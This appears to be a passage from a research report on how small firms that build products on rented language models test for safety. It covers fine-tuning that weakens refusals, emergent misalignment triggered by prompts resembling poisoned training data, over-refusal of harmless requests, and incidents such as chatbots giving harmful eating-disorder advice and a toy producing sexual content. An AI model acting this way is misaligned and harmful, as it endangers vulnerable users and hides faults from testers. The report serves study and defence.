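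Signal detection theory separates the two. It measures a model's ability to tell the requests apart as:

*d′* = *z*(share of harmful requests refused) − *z*(share of harmless requests refused)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A model that refuses 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones has a *d′* of 0.84 + 1.28, or 2.12. A model that refuses 90% and 20% has the same *d′*, because it refuses more requests of both kinds but is no better at telling them apart. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones is better at telling them apart.

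In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiments, clearer prompts mostly made the models refuse more, without reliably improving their judgement. An instruction to refuse anything about self-harm would therefore probably make the companion chatbot turn away more people who are asking for help. The firm can find out only by testing the new prompt on both harmful requests and requests for help, since a test with harmful requests alone would make the prompt look like a pure improvement.

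### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) provided the first well-known evidence that fine-tuning can accidentally damage a model's safety training, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They showed that a few examples designed to do harm could undo that training. The more worrying result for an honest integrator, recounted in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026), is that fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers, also weakened it.

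Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the training data contains nothing toxic, so an integrator cannot prevent this by screening the data for toxic content. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety.

Later experiments found the same effect with other models and tasks. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Llama 2 and Mistral complied with more harmful requests after training on school mathematics, on code, or on sorting film reviews into positive and negative, a task similar to scoring CVs. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B became substantially less safe after training on mathematics, though the loss was smaller than after training on harmful data.

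The size of the damage varies greatly. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that compliance with harmful requests rose from below 10% to as much as 87%. But the researchers had selected the harmless recordings likely to do the most damage, so the 87% figure is closer to a worst case than to what a typical company would see.

#### Models adapted to a specialist field

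Medical models give a more realistic picture, because their developers were trying to make something useful. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tested them in Japanese conversations of several turns and compared two with the models they were built from:

| Size | Safety score of original model | Safety score after medical fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 5.60 | 4.50 |
| 32 billion parameters | 6.40 | 4.85 |

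The larger model lost more, so choosing a bigger model would not have avoided the problem.

Fine-tuning a model for medicine can make it safer or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several families of medical models with the original models they were built on. UltraMedical models became safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe, and the result for MedGemma depended on its size. A developer who picks a ready-made medical model therefore can't infer its safety from the original model's score.

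Outside medicine, a firm may have to write its own safety tests. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) created 201 prompts for law and 142 for finance because standard safety tests in those fields were scarce.

Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning can stop models from refusing harmful requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists earlier explanations, such as a few unusual training examples or overly aggressive training settings. It proposes instead that fine-tuning disrupts the internal mechanism that steers the model towards refusing. The audio experiments fit this account, because the models could still recognise harmful requests after they had stopped refusing them.

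Almost all of these studies measured refusals. They say nothing about whether fine-tuning on old scores makes a hiring tool less fair.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on bad examples can also change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

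Insecure code alone does not seem to cause the broad misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment from the original study in which the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, and most of the misbehaviour disappeared. One explanation is that the model treats unexplained bad work as evidence about the kind of character it should play.

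The type of bad data also affects how a model misbehaves. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice give directly harmful recommendations. Researchers do not yet know why such narrow training affects behavior so widely.

A well-meaning integrator would not deliberately train on insecure code, but it might overlook some bad examples in a large dataset. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding good data weakens the effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations, using OpenAI's API, as a small company would. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and collected 100 answers to each.

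On the ordinary questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. The researchers then added a system prompt to request answers formatted as code, as in the training data. With 20% insecure code, the rate rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Even 5% insecure code produced some misaligned answers in this format.

In a second experiment, one-fifth of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o behaved well when someone said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

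These datasets are artificial, and nobody has shown the effect in a small company's product. Biased CV scores are also a much subtler fault than a poisoned recipe. But the experiments expose a flaw in standard tests, which several of these models would have passed. A company that fine-tunes its model should ask its safety test questions in the finished product, with the real system prompt and output format.

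### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to mix examples of good refusals into the training data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which making refusals about 5% of the examples was often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), adding 500 safety examples reduced harmful answers from an estimated 58% to about 8%. With 500 examples, choosing them carefully helped only a little, since random ones reduced the rate to 8.7%.

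Careful selection matters more when the examples vary in quality. *DataRx* (2026) compared two public collections of safety data by mixing each into training on mathematics. A few examples from one collection greatly reduced harmful answers, but adding more examples sometimes made harmful answers more common again. With the other, noisier collection, safety got worse as the collection's share of the training data grew.

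Too many refusals in the training data can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), on a small Portuguese-language model, reports that wrongful refusals nearly doubled when the number of harmful prompts behind the refusal examples rose from 50 to 465. In later training rounds that differed only in the share of general data, the model refused between 5% and 21% of harmless requests, with no steady trend. A company therefore can't copy a proportion from another experiment and assume it will work.

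*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured the trade-off more directly. After safety training alone, a model with 8 billion parameters refused 32–36% of plain harmless requests. Mixing in an equal number of harmless examples cut this to 14–17% but raised the success rate of attacks from 2–3% to 5–8%. Even the lower refusal rate would be too high for a product.

Mixing in good examples may not fully correct a model trained on bad data. Dubiński and colleagues also took models trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The models then passed the standard questions but could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the old training data. Removing bad examples before training is safer than trying to outweigh them afterwards.

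Other remedies change the training procedure or repair the model's internal workings. *RefusalGuard* preserved refusals much better than ordinary fine-tuning did while keeping competitive results in mathematics. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking one internal pattern throughout training reduced broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. Both methods need access to the model that a company renting it normally doesn't have. The company can choose its training data and test the result, but the provider would have to build these methods into its fine-tuning service.

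### What a re-test can find

A test of 100 harmful requests would be enough to detect the largest effects in these experiments. If the companion firm's model refuses 98 of the requests before fine-tuning and 80 afterwards, the firm can be confident that the refusal rate has really fallen. A fall from 98 to 95 could easily be chance, and the firm would need several hundred more prompts to find out.

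| Possible failure | Practical re-test | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker refusals | The same harmful requests before and after the change | Harm that emerges late in a conversation |
| Wrongful refusals | Typical customer requests, including sensitive but harmless ones | Unusual customers |
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow training | Unrelated questions in the product's own format | Triggers that nobody thought of |
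| Invented qualifications | Summaries checked against the original CVs | Errors in rare types of CV |
| Unfair scores | Paired CVs | Bias against groups that the pairs do not cover |
| Missed warning signs | Realistic messages in every language the product supports | New slang and indirect hints |

A small test will often miss very rare failures. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to one suicidal message in a thousand, a test with 500 such messages has a 61% chance of finding no failures. Even if the test finds none, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%. At that rate, an app that receives 1,000 such messages a month would give about six dangerous replies, so its developer also needs to monitor real conversations.

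The firm could save time by using another AI model to grade the answers, as many laboratories do. However, the joint testing exercise found that human checks remain necessary, especially for subtle harms. Grading 500 replies by hand at one minute each takes just over eight hours, which a team of five can manage after each important change. The team may need outside advice on what makes a good reply to a suicidal user.

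Even a perfect score on laboratory prompts would leave the product's risk uncertain. Researchers mostly use single messages, many of them written by other AI models, whereas a companion app's users may talk to it for months. The experiments also count bad answers rather than the resulting harm, so they cannot show, for example, whether a recruiter would notice an invented certificate. Most of the tested models are smaller or older than the best ones an integrator can rent in late 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to those models. However, a company can retest its own model, and that result applies directly to the product it sells.

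## Surveys and interviews on how integrators test

A team of five can run most of the re-tests listed above, but small integrators may not run them. Most of the evidence on what they do comes from asking developers, and most studies focus on whether the product works rather than whether it could hurt anyone. For the screening tool, a quality test would check that the summaries are accurate and that recruiters like the shortlists. A safety test would look for harm to applicants, for example by using the paired CVs. Either test can reveal some faults, such as an invented certificate, but a quality test probably would not reveal a bias against foreign names, because a recruiter could be happy with a shortlist that left out good applicants.

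### How developers of AI agents check their products

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production*, in which Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied agents, products where a model works through a task in several steps and can use tools. From April to November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey replies. Their main survey results cover the 86 systems that were already in production or in a pilot.

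Most of the interviewed teams worked much like integrators. Seventeen of the 20 used closed models, such as Claude or GPT, and 14 used a model without further training. But only five teams were at start-ups, and the other 15 were at late-stage or established companies, which presumably had far more staff than the screening company.

Only 31 people answered the survey's question on how they evaluate their agents, and they could choose several methods. Of these, 74% relied on people to check the outputs, 52% used another AI model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. The 31 were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the true share for human checks could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%.

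The figure for human checks also includes checks by the product's end users, as well as testing by the developer. The screening company could truthfully report human checks if recruiters look at the scores, even if it had never run a test itself. Those recruiters might notice an invented qualification, but they would probably miss unfair scores.

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark, by which Pan and colleagues mean a prepared set of tasks with expected outputs. These teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which test two versions of a product on real users. The other five teams built their own benchmarks, four of them from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets.

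The teams' reasons would apply to the screening company too. Regulated fields have little public test data, and some teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. One standard test does not fit a product that each client customises. Feedback can also be slow. An insurance agent's mistakes may be noticed only when someone loses money or a patient's approval is late. The problem is worse in hiring, because an employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

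#### Safety as a lower priority

The survey also asked practitioners to rank five groups of challenges, and 29 people with deployed systems did so. Core technical performance, which includes reliability, came first for 38%. Transparency and governance, which includes bias and fairness, came first for 3% (one person). Pan and colleagues point out that a low rank does not mean a problem is solved or unimportant. Still, a team that spends its time on its top priority will not test for bias soon.

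In the interviews, teams likewise put correctness ahead of security. They limited damage mostly by restricting what their agents could do. Six teams let agents read data but not change anything, and three kept them in a test environment separated from live systems. Small firms can afford such restrictions, which work even against failures nobody has tested for. The screening tool is also restricted, because the employer makes the decision, but this helps little if nobody reads the lower-ranked CVs.

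At least one team kept an old model running beside a new one because upgrades can break an agent's workflow. Developers tend to notice a broken workflow because the product stops doing its job. But if an upgrade made scores less fair, the product would still seem to work.

### Harm as someone else's job

Developers have complained about the lack of good tests since they first built on large language models. Parnin and colleagues studied 26 professional software engineers who were adding AI assistants to products (*Building Your Own Product Copilot*, 2023). The engineers worked largely by trial and error and had to invent their own measures because no standard ones existed. They also worried about safety, privacy and compliance, so a developer who runs no safety tests may still care about safety.

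A worried developer may still think that testing is someone else's responsibility. Brown described the 27 practitioners interviewed by Widder and Nafus (2023) as leaving harms for others in the supply chain to address. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) connects this attitude with the way companies assemble AI products from separate parts, with each developer taking responsibility only for the parts it controls directly. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), which is an analysis rather than a survey, calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment and adds that poor records make failures hard to trace.

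This attitude predates foundation models. The developers studied in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) wanted to prevent harm but left the main responsibility to their users. They felt more personally responsible when someone could be physically hurt. If that is still true, the companion firm's developers would be more likely to feel responsible than the screening company's.

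The same developers usually thought about responsibility in terms of money, customers and the law, and less in terms of ethics. Developers who think this way are more likely to respond to a customer's demand than to a voluntary guideline, which is an argument for putting the paired-CV test into laws and purchase contracts. The evidence for this argument is thin, though, and neither of these older interview studies focused on small firms that rent a model.

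### What Singapore's pilot tested

In February 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), took a more practical approach than a survey and began pairing companies that had generative AI products with specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), 17 companies and 16 testers took part. About half were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including Britain, France and the United States. Several were large organisations, such as Standard Chartered and Changi Airport, but the group also included CheckMate, a volunteer-run scam-checking service.

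The participants had to test the finished product and not just the model inside it. They first chose the risks that mattered most to them:

| Risk | Products |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate, incomplete or unstable output | 15 |
| Breach of rules for the specific use | 9 |
| Harmful content | 9 |
| Damage to reputation | 5 |
| Unfair bias | 5 |
| Weak security | 3 |
| Disclosure of data | 3 |
| Too little transparency for users | 1 |

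Participants here also put quality first, although more of them looked at safety than Pan and colleagues' findings would suggest. This may be because each company worked with a specialist who knew what else could go wrong. Companies that volunteer for a testing programme also probably care more about testing than most.

The testing firm Fairly examined a product that closely resembles the screening tool, MIND Interview's software for screening and evaluating job candidates. Fairly tested it for bias using impact ratios by sex, by race and by both together. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool shortlists 30 of 200 women (15%) and 40 of 200 men (20%), the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign.

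An impact ratio can reveal a bias that nobody thought to look for, such as a penalty for employment gaps that affects more women than men. But the tester has to know each applicant's sex or race, and a low ratio may partly reflect real differences in qualifications. The paired-CV test avoids these problems but covers only the details that someone chose to vary, so a careful company would use both methods.

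Changi General Hospital uses AI to summarise medical reports and recommend follow-up checks. Its tester, Softserve, compared the facts in the summaries with a medical expert's list, then separately worked out which recommendation those facts implied under the medical guidelines. AI Verify Foundation warns that a standard score for summaries may give every fact the same weight, even though one missing fact, such as the number of polyps found in a colonoscopy, can make a summary worthless. The CV summaries raised the same problem, since one that left out six years as a manager could still get a high score.

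The pilot does not show how safe any of these products were. IMDA and the Foundation did not ask for the test results, so outsiders cannot tell whether MIND Interview's software treated applicants fairly. Not asking for results probably made companies more willing to join. The programme has continued since July 2025 as a permanent sandbox, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Companies in it work with specialist testers, whereas an authority supervises the sandboxes under the EU AI Act. The newer case studies in AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) cover recruitment, among other fields.

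#### What proved hard, and what it cost

Finding or creating suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported by 13 of the 17 participants. Companies often had few old records, or had to remove personal details from them and add correct answers before using them. Five participants reported trouble with access to the product or its speed, and five with confidentiality. Four struggled to get enough time from experts in the field, such as doctors. AI Verify Foundation found that companies generally underestimate how much they will need from these experts. A five-person companion firm would have to find such an expert outside the company.

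Most testers used a few hundred test cases. Many of the exercises took 50 to 100 hours of work in total, spread over two to four weeks, and a few took several hundred hours. Participants reported their computing costs inconsistently, but these do not seem to have been large.

At an assumed $80 an hour, 50 to 100 hours would cost $4,000 to $8,000. ACT | The App Association's *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025) reports that small tech firms planned to spend a median of $20,235 on AI in 2025. One such exercise would use 20% to 40% of that budget, and specialist testers may well charge more than $80 an hour. A pilot participant quoted in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance* complained about the cost and complexity of testing and wanted small firms to have easier access to it, and these figures make that complaint believable. Later tests should be cheaper, because the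 company can reuse its test data when it changes the model or the prompt.

### The starter kit

IMDA used the pilot and comments from more than 60 companies to write voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). The kit covers five risks: invented or inaccurate output, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leakage, and prompts designed to manipulate the product. IMDA advises developers to choose the relevant risks and set a pass mark before they test, so that they cannot change it after seeing the results. It also advises them to repeat the tests after significant changes, including a new model or system prompt.

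For bias, the kit recommends a statistical comparison between groups and a test that changes selected details, as the paired-CV test does. It does not recommend a ready-made set of test questions, because what counts as fair depends on the decision. The screening company would therefore know which kind of test to run but still have to write the CVs and decide how large a difference is acceptable.

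Small firms may need this sort of guidance even before they start testing. The kit describes CREX, a start-up whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices and electricity bills. One of its difficulties was knowing where to begin. With help from IMDA and the consulting firm Deloitte, it listed how customers would use the product and then asked what could go wrong in each case. The risks it settled on were wrong emission figures, attempts to make the software report zero emissions, and leaks of customers' data. The method is simple enough for any small team, but most start-ups do not have a government agency and a large consultancy to guide them, as CREX did.

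IMDA also describes Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies. Litmus uses 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95% of answers to be safe, so a chatbot could pass with 80 unsafe answers. For the most serious subjects, such as self-harm, IMDA therefore advises allowing no failures. A result of no failures is stronger evidence of safety when the developer has used more prompts.

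### What fifty prompts can show

Suppose the companion firm sends its chatbot fifty test messages from users in distress and every reply is safe. If the chatbot actually fails in a share *p* of such conversations, the chance that *n* test messages produce no failure is:

Chance of no failures = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A chatbot with a true failure rate of 6% would pass all 50 tests by luck about 4.5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰), so the firm can be roughly 95% confident that the true rate is below 6%. It cannot rule out 5%, because a chatbot with that rate would pass almost 8% of the time. Even after a perfect test, the chatbot might still give about 600 harmful replies in 10,000 such conversations.

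A handy approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the number of prompts. The exact figures are:

| Prompts without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The starter kit suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That is enough to find common faults. If a chatbot fails 10% of the time, a test of 50 prompts will catch at least one failure 99.5% of the time. But meeting the zero-failure mark for self-harm with 50 prompts does not show that failures are rare. IMDA presents these numbers as a minimum and advises developers of riskier products to put more effort into testing unusual cases.

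The companion firm would need about 3,000 prompts without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 0.1%. Grading the replies by hand at one minute each would take 50 hours, roughly as long as one of the shorter exercises in the Singapore pilot. The firm could have an AI model grade most of them, as 14 of the pilot's testers did, and have a person check a sample. If any reply failed, the firm would need more prompts to support the same claim.

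Some published advice on sample sizes is wrong. A guest article in the pilot's report, by a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, says that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence, and the starter kit repeats the figure. That level of confidence requires about 92,000 prompts. With 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 63%. A small firm that relied on the lower number would be much too confident, though few small firms will run even 10,000 prompts.

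These calculations all assume that the test prompts resemble real conversations and differ from one another. Sending the same fifty messages sixty times mostly measures how consistent the chatbot is, so it isn't equivalent to testing 3,000 different prompts. If one programmer wrote all fifty messages, they may also reflect that programmer's idea of how a distressed teenager writes.

Even if the screening tool summarized fifty CVs accurately, it could still be inventing a qualification in 5.8% of CVs, or about 12 of every 200 applicants. The paired-CV test measures a gap between scores instead of counting failures. Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of 10 points across pairs. With fifty pairs, the margin of error on the average gap is about 2.8 points either way, so a measured gap of 2 points could easily be chance. With a thousand pairs, the margin shrinks to 0.6 points, and the same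 gap would be clear evidence of bias. Scoring 2,000 CVs takes little human work, so the company has less excuse for a small sample in this test.

### What small firms know about the law

Firms are unlikely to plan for a legal duty to test if they don't know it exists. In the Netherlands, half of entrepreneurs do not know the EU AI Act, only 7% are well informed about it, and 2–3% are actively preparing for it, according to *SMEs are aware of the possible impact, but do not act*, a survey report from KVK, the Dutch chamber of commerce. Among SMEs with at least ten staff, 44% expect the Act to affect them, compared with 22% of smaller ones.

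These figures cover Dutch businesses in general, most of which only use AI as customers, if they use it at all. A bakery that writes advertisements with a chatbot has little reason to study the Act. Companies that sell hiring tools probably know more, because their customers ask about it. But KVK's results suggest that the smallest firms, which include five-person integrators, are the least likely to realise that the law concerns them.

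Many other surveys of small businesses treat them as users of AI. Poland Insight (2026) reports that employees of Polish small firms often use AI tools through private accounts, which could expose company data. Enterprise Europe Network's *AI’s entry into practice is hampered by the “operability trap”* describes Czech business owners who spend 80% of their time on daily operations and often have only weekends to test new tools. A small integrator's founders may be just as short of time, but neither survey included them.

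Small size does not explain every gap. ISACA, an association for professionals in fields such as IT audit and security, polled people in its field in Europe in 2026 and found that most organisations could not say how quickly they could halt an AI system in a crisis. Many of those organisations probably have specialist staff, since the respondents work in such jobs. A five-person company may find it easier to halt its product, because the person who notices the fault is likely to be in the same room as the person who can switch it off.

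No survey seems to have measured how many small integrators have someone on staff who is responsible for safety, or how much time that person has for it. The common belief that they have no safety staff is plausible, but it is an inference from their size.

### Who answers, and who does not

Participants in these studies are unlikely to be typical. Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks and at events about AI agents, and some companies do not allow their staff to give interviews. Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as evidence of how practitioners work, not as precise estimates of how common each practice is. Developers who attend such events probably test more than those who do not. Developers may also overstate how much they test, because few people like to tell a researcher that they released a product after little testing.

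The surveys could also miss some testing. A founder who reads a hundred outputs every Friday may not call that evaluation and could answer "no" when asked about formal tests. On balance, though, the surveys more likely overstate than understate how much small integrators test, at least for safety.

Surveys that do reach small tech firms tend to cover topics other than testing. ACT | The App Association's *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs* describes an online poll of more than 1,000 SMEs in the United States, the EU and Britain, a much larger sample than in any of the studies of testing. The poll covered where firms use AI, how much they invest and which obstacles they expect, and the association used it to argue against EU-style regulation.

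A future survey could avoid much of this uncertainty by asking for specific evidence, such as the date of the last safety test and the number of prompts and failures. The screening company could say it tests for bias after comparing two CVs once, but it would find it harder to invent a file of a thousand CV pairs. Until someone collects such records from very small firms, studies of code repositories and live apps are the best available check on what developers say.

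## Audits and incidents: what deployed products show

Outsiders can check developers' claims about testing by reading their code, if it is public, or by trying the product. The code shows which tests a developer has saved, but not how the product responds to customers. Outsiders can see those responses by using the product, but they can seldom tell whether the model, the prompt or a missing filter caused a bad one.

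### Tests in public code

Developers of AI agents mostly test the ordinary software around the model. In *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks and Agentic Applications*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 39 frameworks for building agents and 439 applications. More than 70% of the testing effort went into ordinary software, such as the agent's tools and workflow. Less than 5% went into the part where the model decides what to do, and about 1% of the tests covered prompts.

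If the screening company followed this pattern, it would have many tests that check whether CVs upload properly and scores sort correctly, but almost none that check whether rewording a prompt changes the scores. Programmers have a practical reason to test this way. Sorting the same scores always gives the same list, so a test can compare that list with the right answer, but a model may summarise the same CV differently each time.

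*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) covers tests and safeguards in 157 open-source agent projects. The code contained many kinds of checks, but rarely tests for failures peculiar to agents. Few projects tested what happens when someone attacks the agent, when it reaches the limits of what it may do, or when a mistake carries over from one tool to the next. According to the study, a safeguard in the code may also not work once the product is in use.

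Nobody seems to have counted how many small companies' products use a safety filter, and estimating the number from public code would be unreliable. A project that uses OpenAI's moderation service has to call it in the code, where anyone can find the call. Azure's default filters run on Microsoft's servers without such a call, so a project with no visible filter may still have one. Another project may call a filter but ignore what it flags.

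These results fit the interviews by Pan and colleagues, in which 15 of 20 teams had no benchmark. Interviews probably overstate testing, because developers may exaggerate, while code probably understates it, because informal checks leave no test file. Both suggest that agents get little testing for harmful behaviour, so that conclusion is fairly safe. It is less certain for small companies' commercial products, because most of those companies keep their code private and many open-source projects have no paying customers.

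### Audits of custom chatbots

Many small developers publish chatbots in a larger company's store, where researchers can test hundreds of them at once. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, collected 786,036 apps from six stores and identified 15,996 (about 2%) that produced harmful content, such as hate speech. Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested 782 custom chatbots in OpenAI's store and found signs that 58.7% broke OpenAI's usage policies.

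The gap between 2% and 58.7% probably comes more from the methods than from the chatbots. Rodriguez and colleagues studied only romantic, cybersecurity and academic chatbots, used prompts written to provoke each one, and counted any breach of the policies, including help with cheating at school.

They also found that most of the violations came from the underlying model, not from anything the developers had added. The developers had therefore seldom made the model worse, but they also hadn't added the restrictions their chatbots needed. Changing the model would fix many of these chatbots at once, but it could also block legitimate uses, since a security company may need code that a student's chatbot should refuse to write.

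Smaller audits can examine conversations more closely. The Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026) describes a test of five therapist characters on Character.AI. Several encouraged negative attitudes towards medical professionals and gave potentially harmful advice. Most filters would probably miss such replies, because distrust of a doctor is neither hate nor violence. The companion firm would have to check for them itself, ideally with a clinician's help.

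### Three hundred million open messages

An app can also harm its users through ordinary software errors. 404 Media reported in early 2026 that a security researcher called Harry had found a way to access the stored conversations of Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes users' messages to models from other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) puts the app's user count at more than 50 million, though an app with that many users can still have a small staff.

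The developer kept the conversations in Google Firebase, which many mobile apps use to store data. By default, Firebase makes it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user, and in this app that status was enough to open the storage. Harry said he could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. He copied and analysed a sample of a million messages from 60,000 users. The files held complete chat histories with timestamps, the name each user had given the chatbot and the model they had chosen. Malwarebytes notes that some messages reportedly asked for help with suicide.

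The developer could have found the fault in an afternoon by creating a second account and trying to read the first one's chats. The model providers had little chance of finding it, because they could see the messages sent to their models but not the developer's database. Safety filters would not have helped, since they check what a message contains and not who can read it afterwards.

Google, unusually, supplied both Firebase and one of the models. A stricter default in Firebase might have prevented the exposure, much as a stricter filter default can prevent a harmful reply. EU data protection law already requires companies of any size to secure personal data, but regulators often learn of a fault only after someone else has found it. The companion firm holds equally private messages, so it needs an ordinary security test as well as tests of its chatbot's replies.

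### Tessa: an upgrade to a scripted chatbot

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa for people at risk of eating disorders. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that NEDA took Tessa offline in May 2023, less than a week after announcing that Tessa would replace its helpline staff.

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, an eating disorder researcher, designed the original Tessa's content as a prevention programme, and the software company Cass ran the chatbot, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. The team thought AI was not ready for these users and wrote every response in advance, Michigan Public (2023) reported, so the original Tessa could not have invented advice.

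In 2022 Cass upgraded its system and added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to compose new responses. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told the charity and that it would not have approved.

With the new feature, Tessa advised people to cut up to 1,000 calories a day, according to Futurism. *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023) reports that the chatbot also recommended counting calories and measuring body fat, which can make an eating disorder worse. When an advocate reported this, NEDA first dismissed her account, then deleted that statement after seeing evidence she was right.

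Cass, the integrator, knew that the chatbot no longer followed a script, and NEDA, the deployer, knew which advice was dangerous for its users. Preventing the harm required both pieces of knowledge. By NEDA's account, nobody combined them, and the new feature may have been in use for five months or more before the advocate's report.

A default filter would almost certainly have missed the problem, because advice to eat less is common and often sensible. It was harmful here because it went to people seeking help with eating disorders. A model provider monitoring the traffic would have had the same difficulty. But Cass could have caught the problem by asking the new version how to lose weight and showing the answers to an eating disorder specialist. NEDA could have run the same test before deciding to replace its helpline.

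NEDA could also have protected itself with a contract that required Cass to get written consent before changing how the chatbot composes its answers. A legal duty to reassess a product after a substantial change would address the same failure. The AI Act will impose this duty for high-risk systems, which might not include a self-help chatbot. Neither a contract nor a law would have been enough if the reviewers had tested only whether the upgrade worked.

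### Kumma: a teddy bear on a model for adults

Kumma is a $99 talking teddy bear made by FoloToy, a company based in Singapore. In 2025 it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, although owners could choose another model on a website. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested it for the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. They bought four AI toys but could fully test only three, because the fourth could not keep an internet connection.

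When a researcher asked where to find knives, Kumma suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block and advised the user to ask an adult. It gave similar answers about where to find pills, matches and plastic bags. When running on a different model, Mistral Large, it explained step by step how to light a match.

The worst replies came in conversations that lasted from ten minutes to an hour. Kumma, running on GPT-4o, discussed sex in explicit detail and introduced new sexual topics by itself, including role play between teachers and students. The researchers had raised the first sexual topic, and in one conversation they kept asking. PIRG concedes that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions. It also calls the published replies a sample, because the toys did not always answer a question the same way.

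The other two toys did better. Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio that is unrelated to xAI's model of the same name, kept to its limits in long conversations. Miko 3, a small robot, remembered so little of what a user had said that a long chat was much like a series of short ones. But with the user's age set to 5, it still told the user where to find matches.

Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive children's data, so its rocket may have used a model from the same provider as Kumma, though PIRG could not establish which model it used. If the provider was the same, the difference between the toys came largely from what the integrators added, such as prompts, filters and limits on memory.

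#### Who could have stopped it

FoloToy knew it was selling a teddy bear and could have run PIRG's questions before launch. The question about knives would have taken a minute. Finding the sexual content would have required long conversations, because Kumma usually deflected mature topics early in a conversation. Fifty ten-minute conversations take a little over eight hours. If a toy offers four models, its maker has to repeat them for each, which still takes one person less than a working week.

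In August 2025, three months before PIRG's report, OpenAI published a warning that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew. It told PIRG that children under 13 may not use its models, yet it let toy makers build on them. It referred PIRG to policies that require those companies to "keep minors safe". OpenAI also offered toy makers tools to detect harmful content, but PIRG could not tell whether the companies were required to use these tools or whether they did use them.

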